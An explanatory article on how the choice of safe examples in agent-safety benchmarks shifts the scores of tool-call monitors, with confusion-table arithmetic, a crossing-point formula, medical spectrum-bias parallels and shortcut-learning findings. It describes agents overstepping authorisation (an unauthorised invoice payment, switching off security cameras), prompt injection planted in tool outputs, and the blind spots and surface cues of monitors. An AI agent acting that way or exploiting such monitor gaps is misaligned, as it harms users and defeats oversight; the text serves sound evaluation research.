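# How the choice of safe and unsafe examples in agent safety benchmarks affects which monitors score well

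## Agent monitors and the examples they are scored on

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, carries out tasks by calling tools. A tool is a function that does something outside the conversation, such as reading a file, sending an email or moving money. Since a wrong call can destroy data or empty an account, developers often run a second program, called a monitor, alongside the agent to read what it does and label it safe or unsafe. Researchers compare monitors on benchmarks, which are collections of recorded agent behaviour in which each recording has a correct label. A benchmark needs safe recordings as well as unsafe ones, because otherwise a monitor that labelled everything unsafe would get a perfect score. Benchmark builders have a lot of freedom in deciding what the safe recordings look like.

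### Episodes, steps and what a monitor reads

An agent works in a loop. The user writes a request, the model writes out some reasoning and names a tool to call, the tool runs and returns its output, and the model reads that output before choosing its next call. Yuan, He and colleagues (2024), in *R-Judge*, an early benchmark for monitors, write the complete record as

R = (u, [(t, a, f)₁, …, (t, a, f)ₙ])

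where u is the user's request, t the model's reasoning, a the action, f the feedback from the environment, and n the number of turns. Such a record is an episode, though most papers call it a trajectory. A step is one tool call within the episode, taken together with the history that led up to it.

Some monitors work after the run. They receive the whole record and return a label, and Yuan and colleagues also require a written analysis of the risk. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, likewise attach one verdict to each completed episode and none to its individual steps. Other monitors rule on each tool call before it runs. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, define that task as

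yₜ = f(aₜ, Hₜ, u, T)

Here f is the monitor, aₜ the proposed call, Hₜ all earlier actions and outputs, u the request, T the tool descriptions (if the monitor has them), and yₜ the label. A monitor that checks a call before it runs can stop the harm, but it has to classify the call without observing its effects.

Both arrangements are in everyday use. OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents reads everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning, and passes serious cases to a human within 30 minutes, according to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a note by one of the company's researchers. It does this after the session ends, the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. The coding agent Claude Code has the other kind of monitor, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Calls that cannot change anything, such as file reads, skip the monitor.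 For other calls, it sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The developers remove the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve a call, and they remove tool outputs because hostile text enters through them. They accept that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. This monitor became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

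A monitor's inputs also limit what it can react to. A monitor that never reads tool outputs cannot raise an alarm about an odd phrase on a web page, whether or not the alarm would be justified.

Many monitors are guard models, which are language models trained for this job. Others are general-purpose models with a suitable prompt, or simple hand-written rules. Most model-based monitors can produce a label and also a number, such as the probability that a step is unsafe, and flag the step when the number passes a threshold.

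### The invoice

*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes an agent whose user has asked it to reconcile an invoice, which means checking it against the records. The agent issues a payment call with the right vendor and the right amount. The call is unsafe because the user authorised only a review. An identical call would have been safe if the user had written "please pay this invoice".

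So the call alone does not show whether the action is safe. Jiao and Anderson use the term unsafe tool use for actions like this one, whose safety depends on the interaction that produced them. They distinguish this from harmful content, such as instructions for arming a commercial drone, which a reader can recognise from the text alone.

### Where unsafe actions come from

Mou and colleagues separate two causes of unsafe tool calls. One is a malicious user request, such as when a dishonest employee tells the agent to pay an invoice they forged. The other is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read during an innocent task. For example, an invoice file might contain a line telling whoever processes it to send the money to a different account. NIST, the US standards agency, treats agent hijacking as a type of prompt injection. Prompt injection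 works because language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text. NCSC, the British cyber security agency, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the technology "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

Agents also do damage with no attacker anywhere. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who leaves home and asks the agent to turn off the electrical devices, whereupon the agent turns off the security cameras too. Anthropic divides such errors into honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges how much its action will affect, and overeager behaviour, where it understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. The unauthorised payment fits the second description. (The company lists one more possible cause, a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own.)

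These causes leave different traces in the record. A prompt injection leaves planted text in a tool's output, and a malicious request appears in the user's message, but a payment by an overeager agent may leave no suspicious text. A monitor that has learned to look for attack text can therefore miss some of the harm.

### The scores

Benchmark builders sort their examples into safe and unsafe classes. Jiao and Anderson count an episode as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. The boundary between the classes can be a matter of choice. For example, Mou and colleagues label each step safe, controversial or unsafe, and count controversial steps as unsafe in their strict mode.

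Once the classes are fixed, every common score comes from counting how the monitor's flags fall across them. Take an invented benchmark with 100 unsafe and 400 safe examples, on which a monitor produces this table, known as a confusion table:

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe examples | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe examples | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Six scores follow directly from it.

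| Score | Definition | With these counts |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of unsafe examples that the monitor flags | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | Share of safe examples that the monitor flags | 40/400 = 0.10 |
| Specificity | One minus the false-alarm rate | 360/400 = 0.90 |
| Precision | Share of the monitor's flags that fall on unsafe examples | 80/120 = 0.67 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.73 |
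| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85 |

Some sources use other names for these measures. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate, which is the same as the false-alarm rate, and a false-negative rate, which is one minus recall and would be 0.20 here.

F1 averages precision and recall in a way that stays close to the lower of the two, so a monitor with good recall and poor precision cannot have a high F1. It also does not count the 360 safe examples that the monitor correctly passed. Macro-F1 partly corrects this by computing F1 a second time with the safe class as the target, which gives 0.92 here, and averaging the two results to get 0.83.

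Researchers use balanced accuracy because plain accuracy, the share of all examples labelled correctly, overstates how well a monitor performs when one class is much larger than the other. The monitor in the table has an accuracy of 440/500, or 0.88. A monitor that never flagged anything would still have an accuracy of 0.80, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as a coin toss.

The last of the common scores, AUC, measures how well the numbers behind a monitor's labels rank unsafe examples above safe ones. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the share of all possible pairs of one unsafe and one safe example in which the unsafe example receives the higher number, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0.5 is what chance would give.

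The table shows only whether the monitor flagged each example, so a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0. There are 100 × 400 = 40,000 pairs of one unsafe and one safe example. The monitor flags the unsafe example and passes the safe one in 80 × 360 = 28,800 pairs, and does the reverse in 20 × 40 = 800. The other 10,400 pairs are ties, which count as half each and add 5,200. The AUC is therefore 34,000/40,000 = 0.85. When a monitor has only two possible outputs, its AUC always equals its balanced accuracy. A monitor with graded scores could produce exactly these flags and have an AUC anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98, depending on how its scores ranked the examples in the tied pairs.

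### Four ways to fill the safe class

The simplest safe example is an ordinary task with no attack and nothing that encourages unsafe behavior. Jiao and Anderson collected some of their safe examples by running agents on routine banking, travel and office tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection, with the attacks switched off. In the invoice case, the user asks for a review, and the agent reads the file and reports that the figures agree.

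**Episodes with attack text that did no harm.** Jiao and Anderson also ran the same tasks with instructions planted in the tool outputs. They labelled a run unsafe only if the agent completed the planted task, so a resisted attack, where the agent read the injection and ignored it, counted as safe. In the invoice case, a planted line demands a transfer to a new account, and the agent finishes its review without sending anything. AgentDoG, a guard model for whole episodes, follows the same labelling convention. *DriftNet* (2026) points out the drawback that resisted attacks are then not separated from other safe episodes.

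In a **near-miss**, the agent comes close to harm, or starts a harmful act but does not complete it. Yuan and colleagues describe their safe cases as those where agents "may cause safety issues but actually do not". In the invoice case, the agent has permission only to review, but it drafts a payment and then stops to ask whether to send it.

Benchmark builders disagree about how to label near-misses. Suppose the agent sends the payment but the bank declines it. *AgentAuditor* (2025) counts clear intent to do harm as unsafe even when outside circumstances prevent the harm, so it would probably label this episode unsafe. *Workerville* (2026), in its criteria for high-impact operations, counts planning and preparation as safe as long as no harmful change goes through, so it could label the same episode safe.

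**Edited twins.** A builder can also edit an unsafe episode to make it safe. In the invoice case, the builder changes the user's message from "review" to "review and pay" and leaves the rest of the episode, including the payment call, unchanged. Two such examples form a matched pair if they differ only in the fact that makes one of them unsafe. For matched pairs, Jiao and Anderson use rank accuracy, a metric related to AUC that compares each unsafe example only with its own partner.

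Some twins are much more alike than others. Yuan and colleagues made some of their safe examples by replacing the agent's risky action with a safe one, so a monitor could tell those twins apart from the action alone. It could not do that with the two invoices, where the edit is in the request. Li and colleagues generate safe and unsafe versions from one scenario outline, and in the safe version the risk is "removed, resisted, or correctly handled". This method can produce several of the kinds of safe example described above, so knowing that a benchmark uses paired examples is not enough to tell what its safe class contains.

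### Monitors keyed on surface actions

A surface cue is a feature that a program can detect without judging safety. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) built several deliberately crude rules from such cues, none of which uses the user's request. One checks for a particular tag around outside text, combined with a tool whose name begins with a verb such as "send" or "delete". Another stores which label each tool's calls usually carry, and a third uses the average length of the agent's shell commands.

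A monitor keyed on surface actions behaves like one of these rules, whether someone wrote it that way or a guard model learned to do so in training. It responds to how an action looks, but the labels are supposed to track something else. *DreamGuard* (2026), for example, marks a step as hazardous only if carrying it out would cause a concrete hazard, so looking unsafe is not enough. A surface cue can still be valid evidence, such as a tag that marks text as coming from outside. It becomes a shortcut when it predicts the label in one dataset only because of patterns specific to that dataset, and fails where those patterns no longer hold.

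In the invoice example, a rule that flags every payment call catches the unauthorised payment. It allows the plain review and the review with the planted line, since neither contains a payment. But it also flags the payment that the user requested, so its score depends on which of these episodes the builders chose as their safe examples.

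## How the mix of safe examples sets a monitor's score

The rule that flags every payment call has a false-alarm rate equal to the share of safe episodes in which the user asked for a payment. If the builders put an authorised payment in one of every twenty safe episodes, the rate is 0.05. If they put one in half of the safe episodes, the rate is 0.50, although the monitor is the same.

### False alarms as a weighted average

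The same arithmetic holds for any monitor. Divide the safe class into kinds, such as ordinary tasks, resisted attacks and near-misses. Let wₖ be the share of the safe class that belongs to kind k, and fₖ the share of that kind that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate on the whole benchmark is

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where the weights add up to 1. The f's describe the monitor, and the benchmark's builder chooses the w's. F always lies between the monitor's lowest f and its highest. A monitor with similar rates on every kind of safe example therefore gets about the same F from any benchmark, while a monitor with very uneven rates can get almost any F.

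Most of the other scores also depend on the mix of safe examples. Balanced accuracy equals (recall + 1 − F)/2, so it falls by half a point for each point that the false-alarm rate F rises. AUC compares pairs that each contain one safe example, so the AUC on the full benchmark is the average of the AUCs against each kind of safe example, with the same weights w. False alarms also lower precision and F1, though neither is a weighted average across the kinds.

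Recall depends only on the unsafe examples, as long as the monitor's threshold stays where it is. But suppose a developer sets the threshold so that no more than 1% of safe examples raise an alarm. A safe class with more difficult examples then forces the threshold up, and recall falls. (Recall is also a weighted average in its own right, over the kinds of unsafe example.)

For two monitors A and B, the gap between their false-alarm rates is the weighted average of their gaps on each kind. If A has the lower rate on every kind, no choice of weights can put B ahead. If each monitor is better on some kind, the weights decide. With just two kinds, call A's rates a₁ and a₂, call B's b₁ and b₂, and let p be the share of the safe class that belongs to the second kind. Suppose A is better on the first kind and B on the second. Setting the two totals equal,

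(1 − p)a₁ + p·a₂ = (1 − p)b₁ + p·b₂

and solving for p gives the crossing point:

p* = (b₁ − a₁) / [(b₁ − a₁) + (a₂ − b₂)]

Monitor B scores higher than monitor A when the second kind's share of the safe examples exceeds A's advantage on the first kind divided by the sum of that advantage and B's advantage on the second kind. If A's advantage is small and B's is large, a small share of the second kind is enough to put B ahead.

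### Two monitors that change places

AgentDojo-Traj, a part of Mou and colleagues' benchmark made from AgentDojo runs cut into single steps, has 1,220 steps, of which 352 are unsafe and 868 are safe. AgentDojo's attack template wraps the planted instructions in a tag that reads INFORMATION. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found this tag in the history of all 352 unsafe steps and 321 of the safe steps, but not in the other 547 safe steps. A step with the tag in its history can still be safe because the label depends on the action the agent is about to take, not on the text it has read.

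They then compared the recorded decisions of seven monitors on the two groups of safe steps. The monitors included TS-Guard, a guard model that Mou and colleagues trained for this task, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model from Anthropic prompted with a description of it. Haiku flagged 2 of the 547 untagged safe steps (0.4%) and 239 of the 321 tagged ones (74.5%). TS-Guard flagged 33 of the untagged steps (6.0%) and 31 of the tagged ones (9.7%).

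So Haiku is the better monitor on untagged steps and TS-Guard is far better on tagged ones. Putting the four rates into the formula gives

p* = (0.0603 − 0.0037) / [(0.0603 − 0.0037) + (0.7445 − 0.0966)] = 0.080

The two monitors tie when about 8% of the safe steps carry the tag. The raw counts give the same figure. On the 547 untagged safe steps, TS-Guard has 31 more false alarms than Haiku. On the tagged steps, Haiku has 208 more than TS-Guard, or 0.65 more per step. At that rate, about 48 tagged steps would offset the 31 false alarms. The safe class would then have 595 steps, about 8% of them tagged.

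| Share of safe steps with the tag | Haiku's false-alarm rate | TS-Guard's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% | 6.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| 8% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 37% (as released) | 27.8% | 7.4% |
| 100% | 74.5% | 9.7% |

Haiku's false-alarm rate is almost four times TS-Guard's on the benchmark as released, but would be less than a fifth of it with 1% of steps tagged. Nearly all of this change comes from Haiku, since TS-Guard's rate barely changes from the top of the table to the bottom.

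The reversal is not in doubt, but the exact crossing point is uncertain, mainly because it depends on TS-Guard's 33 flags on untagged steps. The 95% interval for that flag rate is about 4.3% to 8.4%, which would put the crossing between 6% and 11%. Both ranges are a little too narrow because they treat steps as independent, when many come from the same episode.

Balanced accuracy depends on recall as well as false alarms. Mou and colleagues report that TS-Guard's recall on these steps is 0.895. Haiku's is probably higher, since it flagged all 32 unsafe steps in a sample that Demirkiran and Ernstberger used for a separate experiment. If Haiku's recall were a perfect 1 on all 352 unsafe steps, the two monitors would tie on balanced accuracy with about 23% of safe steps tagged, instead of 8%. In the released mix, where 37% are tagged, TS-Guard would still lead by 0.91 to 0.86. With half as many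 tagged steps, the ranking on this score would be reversed.

The other five monitors were also general-purpose models with a prompt, two from Anthropic and three from OpenAI.

| Monitor | Tagged safe steps flagged | Untagged safe steps flagged | Rate on all safe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 of 321 | 0 of 547 | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13 of 321 | 0 of 547 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19 of 321 | 2 of 547 | 2.4% |
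| GPT-5.5 | 17 of 320 | 6 of 547 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36 of 321 | 4 of 547 | 4.6% |

All seven monitors flagged tagged safe steps more often than untagged ones. (GPT-5.5 returned one invalid answer on a tagged step.) The tag may not have caused the extra flags, because the two groups also differ in what the user asked and what the agent was doing.

Opus 4.8 has the lowest false-alarm rate on tagged steps and ties for the lowest on untagged ones, so no reweighting of these two groups can give another monitor fewer false alarms. Haiku's rank depends most on the mix. It ties for third of seven on untagged steps alone, with the same two flags as Sonnet 5, but comes last by a wide margin on tagged steps alone. Luna and TS-Guard also swap ranks when about 77% of safe steps are tagged, but this is weak evidence because they differ by only five flags out of 321 on the tagged steps.

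### A tag and eleven verbs

Unlike Haiku, which reads the step, the crude tag-and-verb rule checks only whether the history contains the INFORMATION tag and whether the tool name begins with one of 11 action verbs. Demirkiran and Ernstberger report that the rule has a recall of .972, an F1 of .802 and a balanced accuracy of .894.

Those three figures are enough to recover the rule's confusion table. What follows is a calculation from rounded published numbers, not a set of counts that they printed. A recall of .972 on 352 unsafe steps means 342 hits and 10 misses, and they mention ten misses elsewhere in the paper. F1 can also be written as

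F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

so .802 = 684/(694 + false alarms), which gives 159 false alarms. With 158 or 160, F1 would round to a different third decimal. The balanced accuracy that follows from 159 is .894, which agrees with the published one. And since the rule cannot fire without the tag, all 159 false alarms must fall on the 321 tagged safe steps. Its false-alarm rate is therefore 49.5% on tagged steps and zero on untagged ones.

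The counts make it possible to re-score the rule against other sets of safe steps while keeping the same 352 unsafe steps. The table below gives balanced accuracy for this rule, an even cruder rule that flags any step with the tag in its history, and TS-Guard.

| Safe class | Tag alone | Tag plus verb | TS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 547 untagged steps only | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.917 |
| All 868 safe steps, as released | 0.815 | 0.894 | 0.911 |
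| The 321 tagged steps only | 0.500 | 0.738 | 0.899 |

If the builders had used only untagged steps as safe examples, a search for one word would have been a perfect monitor. The tag-plus-verb rule would have scored 0.986 on both balanced accuracy and F1, and both rules would have beaten a guard model trained for the task. When the safe examples are all tagged steps, the one-word search does no better than chance, because every safe and unsafe example contains the word. The tag-plus-verb rule still scores 0.738, entirely because of its verb list. The list helps because an agent that sends or deletes something after reading an injection is more likely to be obeying it than an agent that goes on to read another file.

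The tag-plus-verb rule and TS-Guard have the same balanced accuracy when about 30% of safe steps are tagged. In the released benchmark, 37% are tagged, so TS-Guard, the trained model, scores higher, but only by a small margin.

The rule's F1, unlike its balanced accuracy, is .802 with or without the 547 untagged steps. F1 does not count safe steps that a monitor correctly passes, and the rule passes every untagged step. Adding safe examples that a rule always gets right therefore raises its balanced accuracy but does not change its F1. F1 alone does not show whether a benchmark includes such examples.

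Of the eight monitors that Mou and colleagues tested on AgentDojo-Traj, only TS-Guard, with an F1 of .862, scored higher than the rule's .802. ShieldAgent-THU, another guard model for agents, has the same recall as the rule, .972, but an F1 of .589. By the same arithmetic, it raised about 467 false alarms, compared with the rule's 159. At least 146 of ShieldAgent-THU's false alarms must be on untagged steps, since there are only 321 tagged ones to flag.

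Demirkiran and Ernstberger fixed their verb list after looking at the data, which gave the rule an advantage that the eight monitors did not have, so this ranking deserves less weight. They present the rule as a diagnostic and don't claim that anyone should deploy it. Still, a rule this simple should not be able to outscore seven of the eight monitors on a test of judgement. It can do so partly because of the 547 untagged steps and partly because it errs on only half of the tagged ones.

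### A safe class made only of look-alikes

Keeping only the safe steps that resemble unsafe ones fixes one error but introduces another.

The tag-alone rule does no better than chance against tagged steps (balanced accuracy 0.500), but it could still be useful as a first filter when few safe steps have the tag. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent carries out 10,000 safe steps in ordinary work and 100 of them have the tag in their history. The rule would flag only those 100, a false-alarm rate of 1%. A developer could send flagged steps to a slower and more expensive monitor, which would then have to check only 1% of the safe steps. If the unsafe steps were like those in AgentDojo-Traj, the second monitor would still receive all of them.

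Every unsafe step in AgentDojo-Traj follows a planted instruction inside a known tag. The filter would miss an unauthorised payment made by an overeager agent. Attackers outside a benchmark also do not label their text, so a real filter would have to look for a mark that the developer's own software puts around outside content. The filter's main weakness is therefore the unsafe steps it would miss. A safe class of look-alikes does not reveal those, and shows only that the filter cannot tell one tagged step from another.

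On the same 10,000 steps, TS-Guard would raise about 607 false alarms at its published rates, against 111 for Haiku. Someone who had seen only a benchmark of tagged steps, where Haiku flags three in four safe steps, would have picked TS-Guard, even though it would interrupt the agent more than five times as often on these 10,000 steps. This comparison assumes that the untagged AgentDojo steps represent ordinary work, which is doubtful because they come from a small set of scripted tasks in four domains.

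Tagged safe steps test whether a monitor can tell an agent that is obeying an injection from one that is not, and untagged safe steps test how often it raises a false alarm when there is no attack. A single false-alarm rate mixes the two in proportions that make it a poor measure of either. If the publisher reports the counts for each kind separately, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger did for these seven monitors, readers can weight the two kinds to match their own agent.

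### Spectrum bias in medicine

Medical researchers ran into this problem with diagnostic tests. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of investigations to explain why many tests had seemed promising at first but later proved valueless. They found two main faults. Some studies included too narrow a range of patients with the disease or of people without it. In others, the person reading the test and the person making the diagnosis had not worked independently. Either fault could make a test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and specificity look higher than they were.

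One of their examples was the test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a substance in the blood that doctors hoped would reveal bowel cancer. In an early clinical series, the test came back positive for only one of 43 healthy people, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. But it also came back positive for many patients with noncancerous bowel disease, including a third of those with diverticulitis and 70% of those with inflammation through the full thickness of the bowel wall. The people doctors need to test for bowel cancer tend to have something wrong with their bowels, so the rate in healthy people would understate how often the test gives them a false alarm.

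Later researchers took the term "spectrum bias" from the 1978 paper's discussion of the patient spectrum, though the paper did not use the term itself. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) prefer "spectrum effect", because a test's performance really does differ between groups and both figures may be correct. They attribute many false positives to conditions similar to the target disease, since few markers are specific to a single disease. For example, a protein that rises in heart failure may also rise in kidney failure.

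They also give a hypothetical case in which a family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. One report compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic, and finds that the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. A second report tries the test on the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If one in ten of the doctor's patients has a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection based on the first report's figures, and a 50% chance based on the second's.

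Researchers have since measured the size of this effect, usually with the diagnostic odds ratio. *Clinical validity* (2010), a review of ways to report test accuracy, defines this as the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. For the invented monitor with 100 unsafe and 400 safe examples, the ratio is (80/20)/(40/360) = 36. In a 1999 review of 184 studies, Lijmer and colleagues found that studies with a separately recruited control group gave ratios three times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) as studies that drew everyone from one clinical population (cited in Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, 2021). With a threefold increase in the ratio, a test whose true sensitivity and specificity were both 80% would appear to have about 87% for each.

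A 2006 analysis of 31 meta-analyses, covering 487 studies, examined the extreme version of this design, which compares severe cases with healthy controls. It estimated the inflation at 4.9 times, which is larger but much less certain. Only five of the studies used the design, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so the data are compatible with no inflation. The five studies came from two meta-analyses. The inflation was severe in the one on a laboratory test for a type of bacterial infection, and much smaller in the one on a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

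The size of this effect also varies between monitors. On AgentDojo-Traj, replacing the released safe class with the untagged steps alone would multiply Haiku's diagnostic odds ratio by roughly 100 and TS-Guard's by about 1.2. Recall cancels out of this comparison because the unsafe steps stay the same. Haiku's figure depends on two false alarms and could easily be half or twice as large. No single correction for an easy safe class would work for every monitor's score.

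The mixture formula also works on medical counts. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed cervical smear tests from 1,781 women, some attending routine screening and others referred to a clinic after an abnormal result. Among women without the disease, the smear gave a false alarm for 6% of the 1,250 in the screening group and 40% of the 176 in the referral group. The pooled false-alarm rate is 0.877 × 6% + 0.123 × 40%, or about 10%. If the study had recruited equal numbers of disease-free women from the two settings, the same test's pooled rate would have been 23%.

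Sensitivity also changed, from 70% in screening to 93% in the clinic. The patients with the disease differed between the two settings, and the readers may also have differed in how readily they called a smear abnormal. Elie and Coste could check the readers' part because other pathologists had reread the slides without knowing each woman's history or where she came from. Under blind reading, the false-alarm rates were 8% and 23%, so the gap between the groups shrank from 34 points to 15. This suggests that a good part of the original gap came from what the first readers knew about the patients rather than from the cells on the slides. Each f in the formula is an average over whatever a group happens to contain, and it can change when the reading conditions change. *Clinical validity* makes the same point about sensitivity and specificity in general, calling them "group averages" that also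 vary within subgroups.

Medical researchers still use healthy controls despite these problems. Pavlou and colleagues warn that comparing "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy" may inflate the results of AI programs that read scans. They add that researchers still typically use this design to validate such programs for the first time, because it is convenient and makes the correct diagnosis easier to establish. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, accept it for the early investigation of a new test, but hold that a study of overall clinical performance should closely mimic one that recruits patients as they arrive. By that standard, ordinary tasks are sensible safe examples for a monitor's first test, since a monitor that keeps flagging routine work can be rejected without a harder one. A benchmark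 meant to rank monitors for use needs a mix of examples closer to what those monitors will read.

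## Ordinary tasks as safe examples, and the cues that give the labels away

Ordinary tasks are the easiest safe examples to collect, since a benchmark builder only has to give an agent some harmless work and record the result. But the builder needs a different procedure to get unsafe episodes, and any feature that only one procedure produces will predict the label. A monitor can then score well by detecting that feature, without judging safety.

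### How builders make ordinary episodes

Some benchmark builders start from harmful requests and write harmless counterparts. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) did this in *AgentHarm*, which tests whether agents refuse malicious tasks. They kept each request's topic and removed the harm. For example, one request is to order a forged passport through the dark web, and its counterpart is to email a consular office about a lost passport. Mou and colleagues report that the public version has 176 malicious and 176 benign requests. They ran three language models as agents on both sets, and the 731 labelled steps of AgentHarm-Traj, another part of their benchmark, come from those runs.

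Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote the benign requests to measure how well an agent performs when refusals do not get in the way, not to test monitors. They worded the requests to make refusals unlikely, and the models they tested almost never refused one. The requests are therefore a sensible baseline for an agent's abilities, but they are easy safe examples for a monitor. If language models rarely refuse a request, a monitor built on a language model will probably label it safe.

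Other benchmark builders record honest runs, in which the agent has only its assigned task, and compare them with runs in which it also has a harmful goal. They label each run by the agent's instructions, regardless of what the agent did. The safe and unsafe runs may also have different authors. In part of the public sample of LinuxArena, a set of software environments for testing safeguards on agents, a Claude Opus model generated the 200 honest runs and people wrote the 74 attacks.

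A language model can also write an entire episode, including the tool outputs. Jiao and Anderson report that the developers of the guard model AgentDoG synthesised more than 100,000 episodes this way and kept about half. ATBench comes from the same pipeline. Using one model to write both safe and unsafe episodes removes some of the differences between the two classes, but not those that arise from how the model writes each class.

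Even after careful matching, safe and unsafe runs can differ in ways that reveal their labels. A 2026 set of 550 safe coding-agent runs used the same model and the same 116 tasks as the unsafe runs it was meant to match, and each task had the same frequency in both classes. Yet all 9,718 shell calls in the safe runs put their text in a field named "command", while the unsafe runs always used "cmd", which has the same effect. A search for one word would have separated the classes almost perfectly, so the builders renamed the field. They also cut the final "submit" call from every run, because all the safe runs ended with one and only 78% of the unsafe runs did. They left some other differences in place, such as the safe runs being about three steps shorter on average.

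### Shortcut learning

Language researchers found this problem before anyone built agent benchmarks. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied SNLI, a large dataset for a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must, might or cannot be true, given the first. Crowd workers created SNLI by reading photo captions and writing one new sentence of each kind for each caption. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the new sentences without the captions. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

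The workers had fallen into habits that revealed the labels. They often wrote a false sentence by adding a negation, and a true one by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Sentences that might be true tended to be longer because the workers added a reason or a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample answer contained the words "animals" and "outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" were signs of a true sentence.

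The problem was how the sentences were distributed across the labels, not any single sentence, and it affected the leading models of the time. Of the three models that Gururangan and colleagues retrained, the best was right on 93.4% of the sentences that the classifier that never saw the captions had also got right, and on 72.7% of the others.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same experiment on sentences written by language models, and classifiers that never saw the first sentence again reached high accuracy. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences also did much better on other language models' sentences than on those written by people. If the same is true of agent episodes, a guard model trained on one synthetic benchmark could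 do well on another because the two share a machine-written style, and its developers could mistake this for a general ability to recognize unsafe behavior.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) group many such cases together as shortcuts, which they define as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail in more challenging conditions, such as real use. They also point to related problems in comparative psychology and education, and suggest that shortcut learning may be common to all learning systems, including biological ones.

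Training reduces a model's errors on the labels, and it makes no difference to that process which evidence the model uses. So a cue is likely to become a shortcut when it tells more about the label than intent does, where intent means what the user authorised and what the agent set out to do. This condition can be written as an inequality. Let q₁ be the share of unsafe examples that have the cue, and q₀ the share of safe examples that have it. A rule that flags every example with the cue has recall q₁ and false-alarm rate q₀. Compare it with a monitor that judges intent, and does so imperfectly, with recall r and false-alarm rate F. The cue gives the higher balanced accuracy when

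q₁ − q₀ > r − F

On the released AgentDojo-Traj steps, the two sides are 0.63 for the INFORMATION tag and 0.82 for TS-Guard, so judging the step is the better strategy. When only the untagged steps are used as safe examples, the values are 1 and 0.83, so relying on the tag is better. Using ordinary tasks as safe examples generally favours shortcuts, because cues that accompany attacks are rare in those tasks and q₀ falls towards zero.

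The inequality treats the two kinds of evidence as alternatives, although a trained monitor can combine them. It also leaves out how hard each is to learn. A tag or a field name is much easier to learn than the limits of what a user authorised, so the monitor may rely on the cue even when it is somewhat less accurate.

### Predicting the labels without judging safety

A direct way to look for such cues is to try predicting a benchmark's labels with a rule too crude to judge safety. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did this for three datasets in their audit, using a different rule for each.

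The public LinuxArena sample has 932 recordings, many of which repeat the same actions under a different monitor. Removing the repeats leaves 576 episodes with shell commands, of which 176 are attacks and 400 are honest. Ranking these episodes by the average length of their shell commands, with shorter commands counted as more suspicious, separates attacks from honest episodes with an AUC of .910 (95% interval .873 to .941).

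They also trained a classifier on short sequences of characters in the commands, which capture word patterns as well as length. To stop it from memorising the vocabulary of particular environments, they used a group holdout, keeping whole environments out of training and testing the classifier on those. It reached an AUC of .934 overall across the ten environments and at least .900 in each one separately. On episodes from a single agent model, Claude Haiku, length alone still gave .943. So neither the environments nor a mixture of agents accounts for the separation.

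These checks do not explain why the commands differ in length. Testing on a held-out environment also could not reveal a pattern that occurs throughout the collection. If honest runs and attacks have different origins in all ten environments, a classifier that learns the difference in nine of them will also detect it in the tenth.

For AgentDojo-Traj, the crude rule was a lookup table. It stores each tool's most common label and applies it to every later call of that tool. This works well because, for 40 of the 51 tools in the dataset, every call to the tool has the same label. In a test that kept all steps from one interaction together but mixed the four task domains, the lookup had an F1 of .901 and a balanced accuracy of .925, both higher than TS-Guard's scores on the same dataset. The comparison favors the lookup, which learned from AgentDojo-Traj's own labels, while TS-Guard's training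 data contained no AgentDojo runs.

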